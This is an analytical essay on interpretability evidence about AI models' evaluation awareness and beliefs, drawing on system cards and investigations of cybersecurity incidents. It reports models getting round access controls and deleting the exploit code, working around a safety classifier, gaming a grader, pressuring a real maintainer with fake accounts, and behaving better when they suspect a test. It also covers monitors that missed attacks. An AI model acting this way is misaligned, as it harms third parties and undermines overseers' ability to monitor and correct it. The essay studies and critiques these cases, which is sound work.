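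The percentages themselves mean little, as the researchers say. If the 50 readings were independent, 26% of transcripts would be flagged even if only about 0.6% of descriptions indicated awareness. With the same share of descriptions indicating awareness, sampling 500 tokens would flag 95% of transcripts. A safety case could use the measure to compare two tests, but not to claim that the model suspected nothing in the other 74% of cases.

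The identity link is less secure. A description that identifies the text as typical of AI benchmarks would count as awareness, but a model can recognise an exam question without believing it is sitting an exam. To test the connection with belief, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were within the noise. In one example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a chatty message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab, which made the situation more believable but also removed the exam format. Devbunova's probes for evaluation awareness mostly followed format, and an NLA that did the same would also have passed this test.

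The third manipulation was steering. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the model's activations raised the NLA's readings on six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered them. The researchers built the direction from a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't say so. The result shows that the verbaliser detects this content when it is added to the activations, but doesn't establish what causal role the content plays in an ordinary run.

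Unlike in the other comparisons, the NLA detected awareness in the blackmail test less often than the model stated it openly. The researchers attribute this partly to sampling only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But they also found that the descriptions at tokens right next to an openly stated suspicion didn't include it, which sampling can't explain. If an NLA can miss a suspicion that the model is writing down, its failure to detect one is weak evidence that the model has none.

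### How psychologists validate such measures

Psychologists have long needed to measure qualities, such as anxiety, that have no definitive test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to validate such a measure. Researchers set out how the quality should relate to things they can observe, derive predictions about the scores, and check whether they hold. If a prediction fails, the test may measure something else, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed. Confidence in the test grows as more predictions succeed, especially ones that would fail if it measured something else.

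The study of Opus 4.6 fits this method well. The researchers knew which transcripts came from tests without consulting the NLA, and the readings could have come out the same for tests and real use. But a rival explanation also predicts most of the results. The model may represent only the contents of the prompt, such as an engineer, an affair and a shutdown, without inferring from them that the scenario is a safety test. The verbaliser, itself a capable language model, might make that inference instead. It would then report more test awareness on tests than on real traffic, and less when the prompts look realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that a verbaliser could make inferences that go beyond the activation. They think it has less opportunity to do so than a model answering a follow-up question about the whole transcript, because it sees only one activation at a time, but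 they describe this as speculation.

Agreement between different instruments would also strengthen the case. Anthropic compared the verbaliser's readings with those of a probe for evaluation awareness in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety. The two correlated only weakly, and the company called the probe somewhat noisy. In another case, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbaliser's text referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no matching feature in their SAE. They were inclined to believe the verbaliser and suspected the SAE was too small to have learned the feature.

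They may well be right, since SAEs do miss concepts. But if agreement is taken to confirm the verbaliser's reading and disagreement only to discredit the other instrument, the comparison isn't much of a test. Mercury thermometers could fail Regnault's comparison because he had a rule for what counted as failure. A developer could similarly decide in advance how well its instruments must agree before it reports that a model suspected something.

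### When the interpreter is a copy

Researchers can verify that readings differ between tests and real use without trusting the verbaliser's descriptions, so this finding isn't circular, even though the verbaliser started as a copy of the model. The attribution link, from these readings to what the model believes, is harder to defend against the charge of circularity. A copy of Opus 4.6 has roughly the same knowledge as the original, including what safety tests look like, so its descriptions could draw on that knowledge as well as on the activation.

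In the auditing benchmark, the target model had learned its biases partly from invented documents about a study at the University of Oxford, and the NLA's descriptions sometimes named that study. The researchers had kept the documents out of the NLA's training data, but they started the NLA as a copy of the target, which had already been trained on them. They think the NLA's training drew out knowledge that the copy already had. An auditor can use a correct clue wherever it comes from, but the source matters a great deal for a claim about what the target was representing at a particular moment.

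Some evidence suggests that the activation contributed. Descriptions from NLAs that read a later layer of the target contained no mention of biased reward models, although these NLAs presumably began with the same knowledge. A more direct test would pair a target that has no knowledge of a certain benchmark with a verbaliser that does. If the descriptions still named the benchmark, the knowledge must have come from the verbaliser.

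Using a copy may have one advantage, because the verbaliser is rewarded for conveying what is in the activation and so may report it honestly even when the target would lie. The researchers hope this is true, but nobody has yet shown it for a model that deceives strategically. One Claude model also wrote the first summaries, and others graded the results. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. This supports the grading but doesn't show that the descriptions were true.

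### What happens when researchers suppress the suspicion

For a safety case, the most important question is whether a model would behave worse if it didn't suspect a test. Anthropic's experiments on this predate the NLA paper and don't depend on a verbaliser. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what Anthropic believed was the first examination of a frontier language model's internals before release. The researchers compared the final model with a version from earlier in its training. On tests for misaligned behaviour, the ten features whose activity had grown most included several labelled as relating to fake or fictional content.

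The researchers collected 14 directions that might support evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels ranging from "fake or suspicious content" to "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted one direction at a time from the activations at every token and observed how the model behaved in 100 artificial scenarios meant to elicit misbehavior.

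In over 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 without steering said that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Steering with any of the directions made it say this less often. With some directions it still never misbehaved, with most of the others it misbehaved in 1–5% of scenarios, and the highest rates were 8–9%. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features of the same length, which reduced the stated suspicion less and never led to misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

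The effect of steering depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always said it suspected a test, and steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, it voiced this suspicion only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without steering. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering, and in some conditions it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, but that training had also improved the model in other ways.

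The random features make it unlikely that just any large disturbance would have caused the misbehaviour. The researchers hadn't standardised the lengths of the four directions derived from pairs of prompts, so the random features are a less complete control for those directions. The researchers also chose the steering strength by looking for large effects that didn't make the output incoherent.

Anthropic says it couldn't rule out two other explanations. A direction might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, or the steering might have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing it, which is unusual for an unsteered model that misbehaves in this way. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature might also make a model more trusting in general, whether or not it had suspected a test. Most of the bad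 behaviour was going along with harmful instructions, which would fit this explanation.

The company repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, using directions for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when unobserved. The control directions came from pairs of harmless sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

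These results are more useful to a safety case than the percentage of transcripts in which the model suspects a test, because they show how the model acts. But they don't give the rate of misbehaviour in real use, because the steered model isn't the one the company releases and steering may remove only part of the suspicion. A developer that had reported zero misbehaviour in 100 scenarios would learn that the true rate might be several percent when the model believes the situation is real, but couldn't give an exact figure.

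The measured rate of test awareness also depends on what is counted. For the final assessment of Mythos Preview, the company reported that in about 29% of transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test. This figure seems to count separate conversations, 71.3% of which showed no unspoken awareness. Of the model's individual turns, 7.6% showed awareness, spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Most full investigations, which can contain several conversations, included some awareness. In real coding sessions by staff, seven of about 2,700 turns showed awareness, or roughly 0.3%.

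### The exploit that deleted itself

Anthropic also used internal readings to interpret misbehaviour in real work. In one internal coding session, an early version of Mythos Preview needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file, where it would run with greater privileges than the model was supposed to have. The model wrote the code to delete itself after running, and added a comment saying that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean.

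Researchers then examined the model's activations at different points in the session. The table separates what they observed from what people concluded.

| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The model used forbidden privileges and removed the code that had given it access | The transcript |
| It called its approach "sneaky" and gave tidy file comparisons as the reason for the removal | The transcript |
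| A feature labelled as concealed or deceptive actions was active as it wrote the line that triggered the exploit | SAE reading |
| Features labelled as strategic manipulation were active as it ran the cleanup commands | SAE reading |
| The cleanup was meant "to avoid detection" | The verbaliser's text |
| The model was aware that its actions were deceptive | Anthropic's conclusion from this and similar cases |
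| The model knew that it was breaking the rules, chose to do so and lied about it | Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* |

The behavior in the first two rows is serious whatever the model intended. The model got around an access control and erased the traces, and a company could decide to restrict it on that basis alone. The internal readings matter for deciding whether the comment about tidy files was a pretext.

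These readings support the view that the model represented concealment, since two kinds of instrument gave consistent results. But code that gains forbidden privileges and then deletes itself is a standard pattern in malware, and a model checking someone else's program might have the same features active when it read this code. In the card, Anthropic doesn't report how active the features are during a security review, or when the model cleans up after a permitted edit. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes an automated search of training transcripts for features of this kind. The researchers had to remove groups of transcripts in which the model was merely reading about a concept or writing fiction, so such false alarms do occur.

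The company did not report steering any of these features in this session, so their causal role is unknown. In another case, a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. When researchers suppressed the feature, the model searched memory less and used ordinary methods instead. When they amplified it, the model also searched less, but because it stopped and refused, calling the task unsafe. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. If so, an engineer can't tell from a high reading alone whether the feature is promoting the action or inhibiting it.

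Anthropic's own readings of similar cases differ. In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission to a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then tried to get the same result indirectly. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but the verbaliser's text described the workaround as legitimate. In the detailed analysis, the company concluded that the model represented getting around a check, but did not conclude that the model thought this was wrong. The summary at the front of the card appears to include this episode among those where the model was aware that its actions were deceptive. Both statements could be true if the model knowingly misled the classifier and considered that acceptable, but someone who read only the summary would probably infer that the model thought it was doing something wrong.

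The NLA paper contains a more cautious example. A rigged calculator returned 492 as the answer to a sum. Opus 4.6 had already worked out the correct answer, 491, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Because nothing similar appeared earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

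Sometimes the transcript makes the internal reading almost unnecessary. In another session, Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a problem in records that it was not supposed to read. It submitted the answer, but wrote in its reasoning that it should make its margin of error "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active then, but they add little because the written reasoning already gives a reason for widening the margin. The readings contributed more at the start of the episode. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the exposure was an accident. That inference is only as reliable as the features' ability to detect a deliberate search.

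News coverage made stronger claims than Anthropic did. The publication Transformer interpreted the active features as showing a model that knew, chose and lied. In another case, Mythos Preview wrote a script that used forbidden macros but also defined an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True". The Decoder called the variable a deliberate attempt to deceive a grader. Anthropic had called it an apparent attempt, and noted that it had not tested whether the model's hidden reasoning about a grader affected its output.

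The company could test why the exploit deleted itself by giving the model permission to edit the files. If the model still removed its temporary code, the explanation about tidy comparisons would become more believable. If it removed the code only when the edit was forbidden, concealment would be the better explanation. The researchers could then suppress the concealment feature just before the model wrote the cleanup step and see whether the code stayed in place.

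Anthropic didn't base its overall judgement of the model on these readings alone. It was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal of its own. Its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, all from earlier versions. This low rate is reassuring about routine work, but it includes only cover-ups that the monitoring could recognise.

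### System cards from June to September

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicate that the model is aware of acting transgressively when it takes reckless or destructive actions. The company had made the same inference from an active representation to awareness in April. It also introduced more detailed measurements of evaluation awareness. For Claude Sonnet 5, it reported that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly. This claim is easier to defend because it treats the reading and its effect as separate findings and doesn't depend on what the model believes.

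Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, places the analysis of internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", next to a check for deliberate underperformance. In April, the analysis was a separate part of the alignment assessment, with its own case studies. The new placement fits this kind of evidence, which can give reasons to trust or doubt a behavioural test but can't yet replace one. In the same card, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Its researchers also examined those incidents with NLAs.

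## An incident investigation that tried to establish what a model believed

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, during a test of its hacking ability. At the time, it wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. If the model mistook a real repository for part of the exercise, the obvious remedy is to build better test environments. If it knew the repository was real, or didn't care, it might do similar damage outside a test.

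The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a fictional company's systems to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Mythos 5 read that one of the fictional users regularly installed a Python package that wasn't on PyPI, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It spent most of the session's roughly 1,880 actions trying to get the package uploaded, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

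### A belief taken from the transcript

Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that the model had believed PyPI was part of the simulation. The company called this kind of belief arguably reasonable given the prompt, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to the same post, the model wrote at one point that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities behind the sites' security certificates and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

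Anthropic withdrew the inference on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It regretted making "strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which the model read evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The July claim had also been hard to reconcile with the company's statement in June that Mythos 5 was aware of its transgressions in other tests.

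For the September assessment, researchers read the model's reasoning, asked it follow-up questions, edited the transcript and reran the model from chosen points, and examined its activations. The table gives the main results for Mythos 5.

| Method | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Tool outputs recognised as real during the run, and judged real by other instances that saw them in isolation | 1% and 79% |
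| Follow-up questions | Answers admitting possible real-world harm, normally and when the question came as a private note | 13% and 27% |
| Edited transcript | Reasoning that the target may be real, without and with added signs of realism | About 11% and 88% |
| Edited transcript | Actions outside the sandbox at the same point | About 45% either way |
| Template lens | Positions with raised hedging words, in control text and where the model called its environment simulated | 8.2% and 11.6% |
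| NLA | Actions with "simulated" in the reasoning and "this is real" in the NLA's text | 44 of 234 |
| NLA | Answers describing the actions as harmless, with repeated signs of rationalisation in the NLA's text | 103 of 2,430 |

### What the model could recognise and what it wrote

The gap between 79% and 1% is the most striking result. In its reasoning during the run, the model described 72% of the tool outputs as part of the simulation and didn't address whether another 27% were real or simulated. It clearly recognised an output as real only three times. Other instances of Mythos 5 could usually tell that the outputs came from real systems, so the model's mistake in the original run wasn't due to a lack of ability.

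Some of the gap is justified, however. A model that has read that there is no internet access should need more evidence to believe otherwise, and the other instances had not read this because they saw each output without the earlier context. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the internet is real, and each output is ten times as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. One output raises the probability to about 9%, and three independent ones raise it to about 91%. The model could therefore reasonably dismiss the first sign of realism, but not hundreds of them.

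The model avoided this conclusion by supposing that the simulation was extremely elaborate. A perfect copy of the internet would produce all of those outputs, so they no longer count as independent evidence against a simulation. But collecting more outputs can't test a theory that fits any output, and the model never ran systematic tests of its own after reaching the internet. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. Anthropic calls the model's assessment of the situation negligent as well as biased, since an exercise is unlikely to require a search for cryptocurrency.

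The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online around action 1,400. It rose again to about 40% after a compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier part of a long session. This suggests that the answers depended partly on how the summary described events. If the model had a belief, it may have been specific to that stretch of text rather than one that Mythos 5 held in general.

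Some answers contradicted each other. In one exchange, the model gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%. In 56% of the cases where the model had admitted some possibility of harm, it then expressed certainty that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale down its actions. Anthropic infers that at least one answer in each contradictory pair can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This may not follow, because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probability estimates can vary considerably with the reasoning it happens to produce first. Two sincere answers could therefore differ because there was no stable belief to report. The effect of calling a question private is harder to explain in this way, though Anthropic describes it as small.

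### Changing the evidence

The researchers edited the transcript at two points, one before the model had done anything harmful and one just before it committed to the upload. They added signs that the systems were either real, such as genuine certificate details, or fake. Signs of realism made the model write much more often that the target might be real, but didn't significantly change how often it acted outside its sandbox. In one rerun, the model wrote that the package index looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

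However, when a tool output plainly stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

The model's stated doubts may have had no influence on its actions. Or they may have influenced them, but the model was willing to go ahead even if a simulation was unlikely. Suppose it would upload the package whenever it considered a simulation at least 20% likely. Signs of realism could then lower its estimate from 95% to 30%, greatly changing its reasoning without affecting its actions. The plain statement would push the estimate below 20% and stop the upload. Such a model would be reckless, but it wouldn't be lying about what it believed. Researchers could look for a threshold by adding evidence in many small steps, though they would also have to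 check that the model wasn't treating the plain statement as an instruction.

The timing of a reminder also mattered. The researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity had followed it. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that this "momentum effect" also influenced how the model interpreted new evidence.

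In another incident, edits could separate two possible beliefs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost identical to that of its fictional target. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. In reruns, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a years-old business barely changed this rate (67%). A banner forbidding access reduced it to about 23%, and most of those cases were harmless page reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. The belief that access was permitted therefore seems to have affected the model's actions, while the belief that the company was fictional did not. But the model had hardly examined the first belief. Whenever the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded that nobody had.

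The July post also described the third incident as partly reassuring. In that incident, an unreleased research model attacked outside systems, recognised a real company and stopped. When the researchers reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Adding a statement to its reasoning that the situation was real raised this to 100%, and adding one that it was simulated lowered it to zero. The original decision to stop depended on evidence that the company was real, but a developer relying on that single transcript would have greatly overestimated how reliably the model stops.

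### What the activations added

The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Anthropic used it to look for unspoken doubt in sentences that called the environment simulated. The lens showed raised activity for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, although the sentences contained no such words. But it showed the same at 8.2% of positions in matched control text, so roughly 70% of the signal would be expected without any special doubt about the simulation. Any doubt could also be about something else in the sentence, such as whether a login would work.

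The NLA's text seems more direct. For example, while the model wrote that it was at a simulated Stripe checkout, the NLA described a real Stripe page that had just loaded. The researchers counted only passages where the surrounding text didn't contain "real" or question whether the environment was real, so the NLA wasn't just repeating those words. But "a real Stripe page" can also mean a working page rather than an error message.

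The NLA's descriptions may also reflect its verbaliser's own assessment of the tool outputs, not what Mythos 5 believed during the run. The verbaliser is probably a copy of the target that sees one activation at a time, which puts it in much the same position as the separate instances that judged 79% of the outputs to be real. It could recognise a genuine Stripe page from details in the activation even if Mythos 5 had not concluded that the page was real. To check this, researchers could run the NLA on a session where the outputs were the same but the model had good reason to think they were simulated.

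The signs of rationalisation came from follow-up answers in which the model described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. Anthropic counted an answer only if at least three of five NLA samples showed such signs at ten or more tokens. One description was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this may simply summarise what the model was doing, because it was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued its attack afterwards.

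The company ran a control for this signal on the research model. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it wouldn't proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it proceeded anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. The researchers found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

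This makes it less likely that the NLA produces such descriptions at random, but the test may have been too small to show much. If the comparison group was the 15 remaining answers to the same question, a signal that occurs at random in 10 of 210 answers would be absent from all 15 about 48% of the time. Reducing that probability to 5% would take about 60 answers, all without a signal.

Even a larger group wouldn't exclude the harmless explanation. An answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for continuing, so an NLA that only paraphrased the text wouldn't report rationalisation either. A better control would use answers in which the model correctly argues for continuing, such as when its task takes place in a simulation and harms nobody. If the NLA described those as rationalisations too, the label would be weak evidence about the model's motives.

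### Why Anthropic trusted the written evidence more

Anthropic calls the internal results inconclusive on their own. NLAs can produce false statements and the T-lens only scores single words, so the company considers a concept meaningfully supported only when both tools give similar results. It trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of edited transcripts and internal readings, which are sensitive to how researchers set them up and leave more room for interpretation.

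This ranking makes more sense as a judgement about how well people understand each method than as one about reliability, since the company had already withdrawn a claim for relying on the model's own words. Researchers know what the sentence "this is a simulation" means, but they may not know what an NLA's "real" refers to. A statement can still be clear without being sincere, and the ranking is least helpful for judging sincerity. Reruns are better suited to that because they don't depend on the model's own explanation of why it acted.

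Anthropic also trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because other language models graded most of the outputs and people couldn't check all of the grades. Suppose a grader misses half the cases in which the model stops. The measured rates would then be 45% for the immediate reminder and 20% for the earlier one, instead of 90% and 40%, but the immediate reminder would still correctly rank higher. The comparison fails only if the grader's errors differ between the conditions, for instance because the inserted text causes grading mistakes.

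By this standard, the two NLA results for Mythos 5 are the weakest in the table, because each is a single rate with no comparison rate. To interpret 44 of 234, we would need to know how often the NLA's text indicates "this is real" when the model has no reason to doubt a simulation. If that also happened 19% of the time, the result would not be evidence of hidden doubt.

### Whether agreement between methods is independent support

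The company finds it notable that the internal results support the same conclusion as the follow-up answers. This agreement adds little if the methods share sources of error, as with two probes that miss the same cases.

The methods used here are not fully independent. The model answered follow-up questions with its earlier reasoning in view, so its answers were likely to repeat that reasoning. The NLA read activations from the same answers, and both internal tools read the same model. The instances that judged outputs in isolation were also copies of Mythos 5. Language models graded much of the text, and a grader that over-reported realism or rationalisation could have affected several results at once.

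Edited transcripts provide the most independent evidence, because the researchers chose the changes themselves and could observe the resulting actions. These experiments support the claims of biased reasoning and recklessness fairly well, along with the comparison between 79% and 1%. They don't show that the model secretly knew the truth, and Anthropic says it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning. The suggestion that its professed confidence wasn't genuine rests on the inconsistent answers and the internal readings, which share the most sources of error.

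The investigation's conclusion about what the model believed matters for monitoring. When the company tested its offline monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning can also make a monitor miss an attack. In the research model's incident, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only actions and their results, and caught the attack only when it could also read what the model had written about the harm. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ.

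### Two investigations of a second incident

Mythos 5 also attacked real people during tests at AISI between 25 and 28 July, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused the change.

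AISI was more cautious about belief from the start. In its August report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The transcript was inconsistent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model as writing that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", although the model apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes a later passage in which the model wrote that "the consequences are genuine" and continued. Saying that the model "believed it was in a simulation" hides these differences. It may have considered the website real, the maintainer fake and the attack permitted, and each of these beliefs needs separate evidence.

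AISI and Anthropic both published fuller investigations on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI took the summary of the session from just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. The researchers then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation. With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But in the simulation it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

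In Anthropic's September experiment, one plain statement had been enough to stop the original upload. Timing may explain the difference, since that statement came in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to its plan. Anthropic's October results fit this explanation. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that an explicit warning placed in the model's notes before the attack began reduced the share of replays in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit proof that the developers were real. A safety case therefore can't assume that a model that responds to a warning at the start of a task will also respond to it later.

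AISI found a similar gap between answers and actions in most of the models it tested, but the size of the gap depended on the question. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. An investigator who treats the answer to one question as the model's belief could reach a different verdict by changing the wording.

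Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. One was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human developers also use such files. Mythos 5 gave such arguments more often than any other model they compared, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so limited ability doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is good evidence of bias, but the researchers knew the maintainer was real and may have noticed bad arguments for the wrong answer more easily than bad arguments for the right one. They could check this by giving the arguments to graders who don't know which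 answer is correct.

The agreement between AISI and Anthropic is stronger evidence than agreement between two tools applied to one transcript, because each organisation designed its own experiments. Their results aren't fully independent, however, because they shared transcripts and discussed findings as they worked. AISI also acknowledges that it relied heavily on the models' reasoning and answers, and that it's unclear how to verify either.

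### Why newer models attacked less often

Both organisations found that Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether the newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they were aware of being evaluated.

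AISI says it can't tell whether the newer Anthropic models attack less because they have better aims or because they recognise what the researchers are looking for. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of samples, whereas the newer models did so much more often.

Anthropic has some direct evidence that training matters. It had left out some early exercises that teach a model to accept failure on impossible tasks, partly because it feared they were making the model lazy, and it now considers the omission a mistake. Researchers later took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But that measurement also came from simulated scenarios, and the exercises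 might have taught the model to recognise impossible tasks as tests. The lower score would then partly reflect the evaluation awareness that worries AISI. Anthropic could check this by comparing the two versions again while suppressing that awareness, as it did with Sonnet 4.5.

A model's suspicion that its environment is simulated can also make it look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's version of the exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, so they might be safer in reality than these figures suggest. AISI still recommends that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification when it attacked a real person.

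METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, can examine some of these questions further. Its agreement with Anthropic covers the four incidents in the September assessment, runs for an initial eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for a separate review. Information about training could be especially useful, because AISI had only indirect evidence that training had favoured completing the task over stopping.
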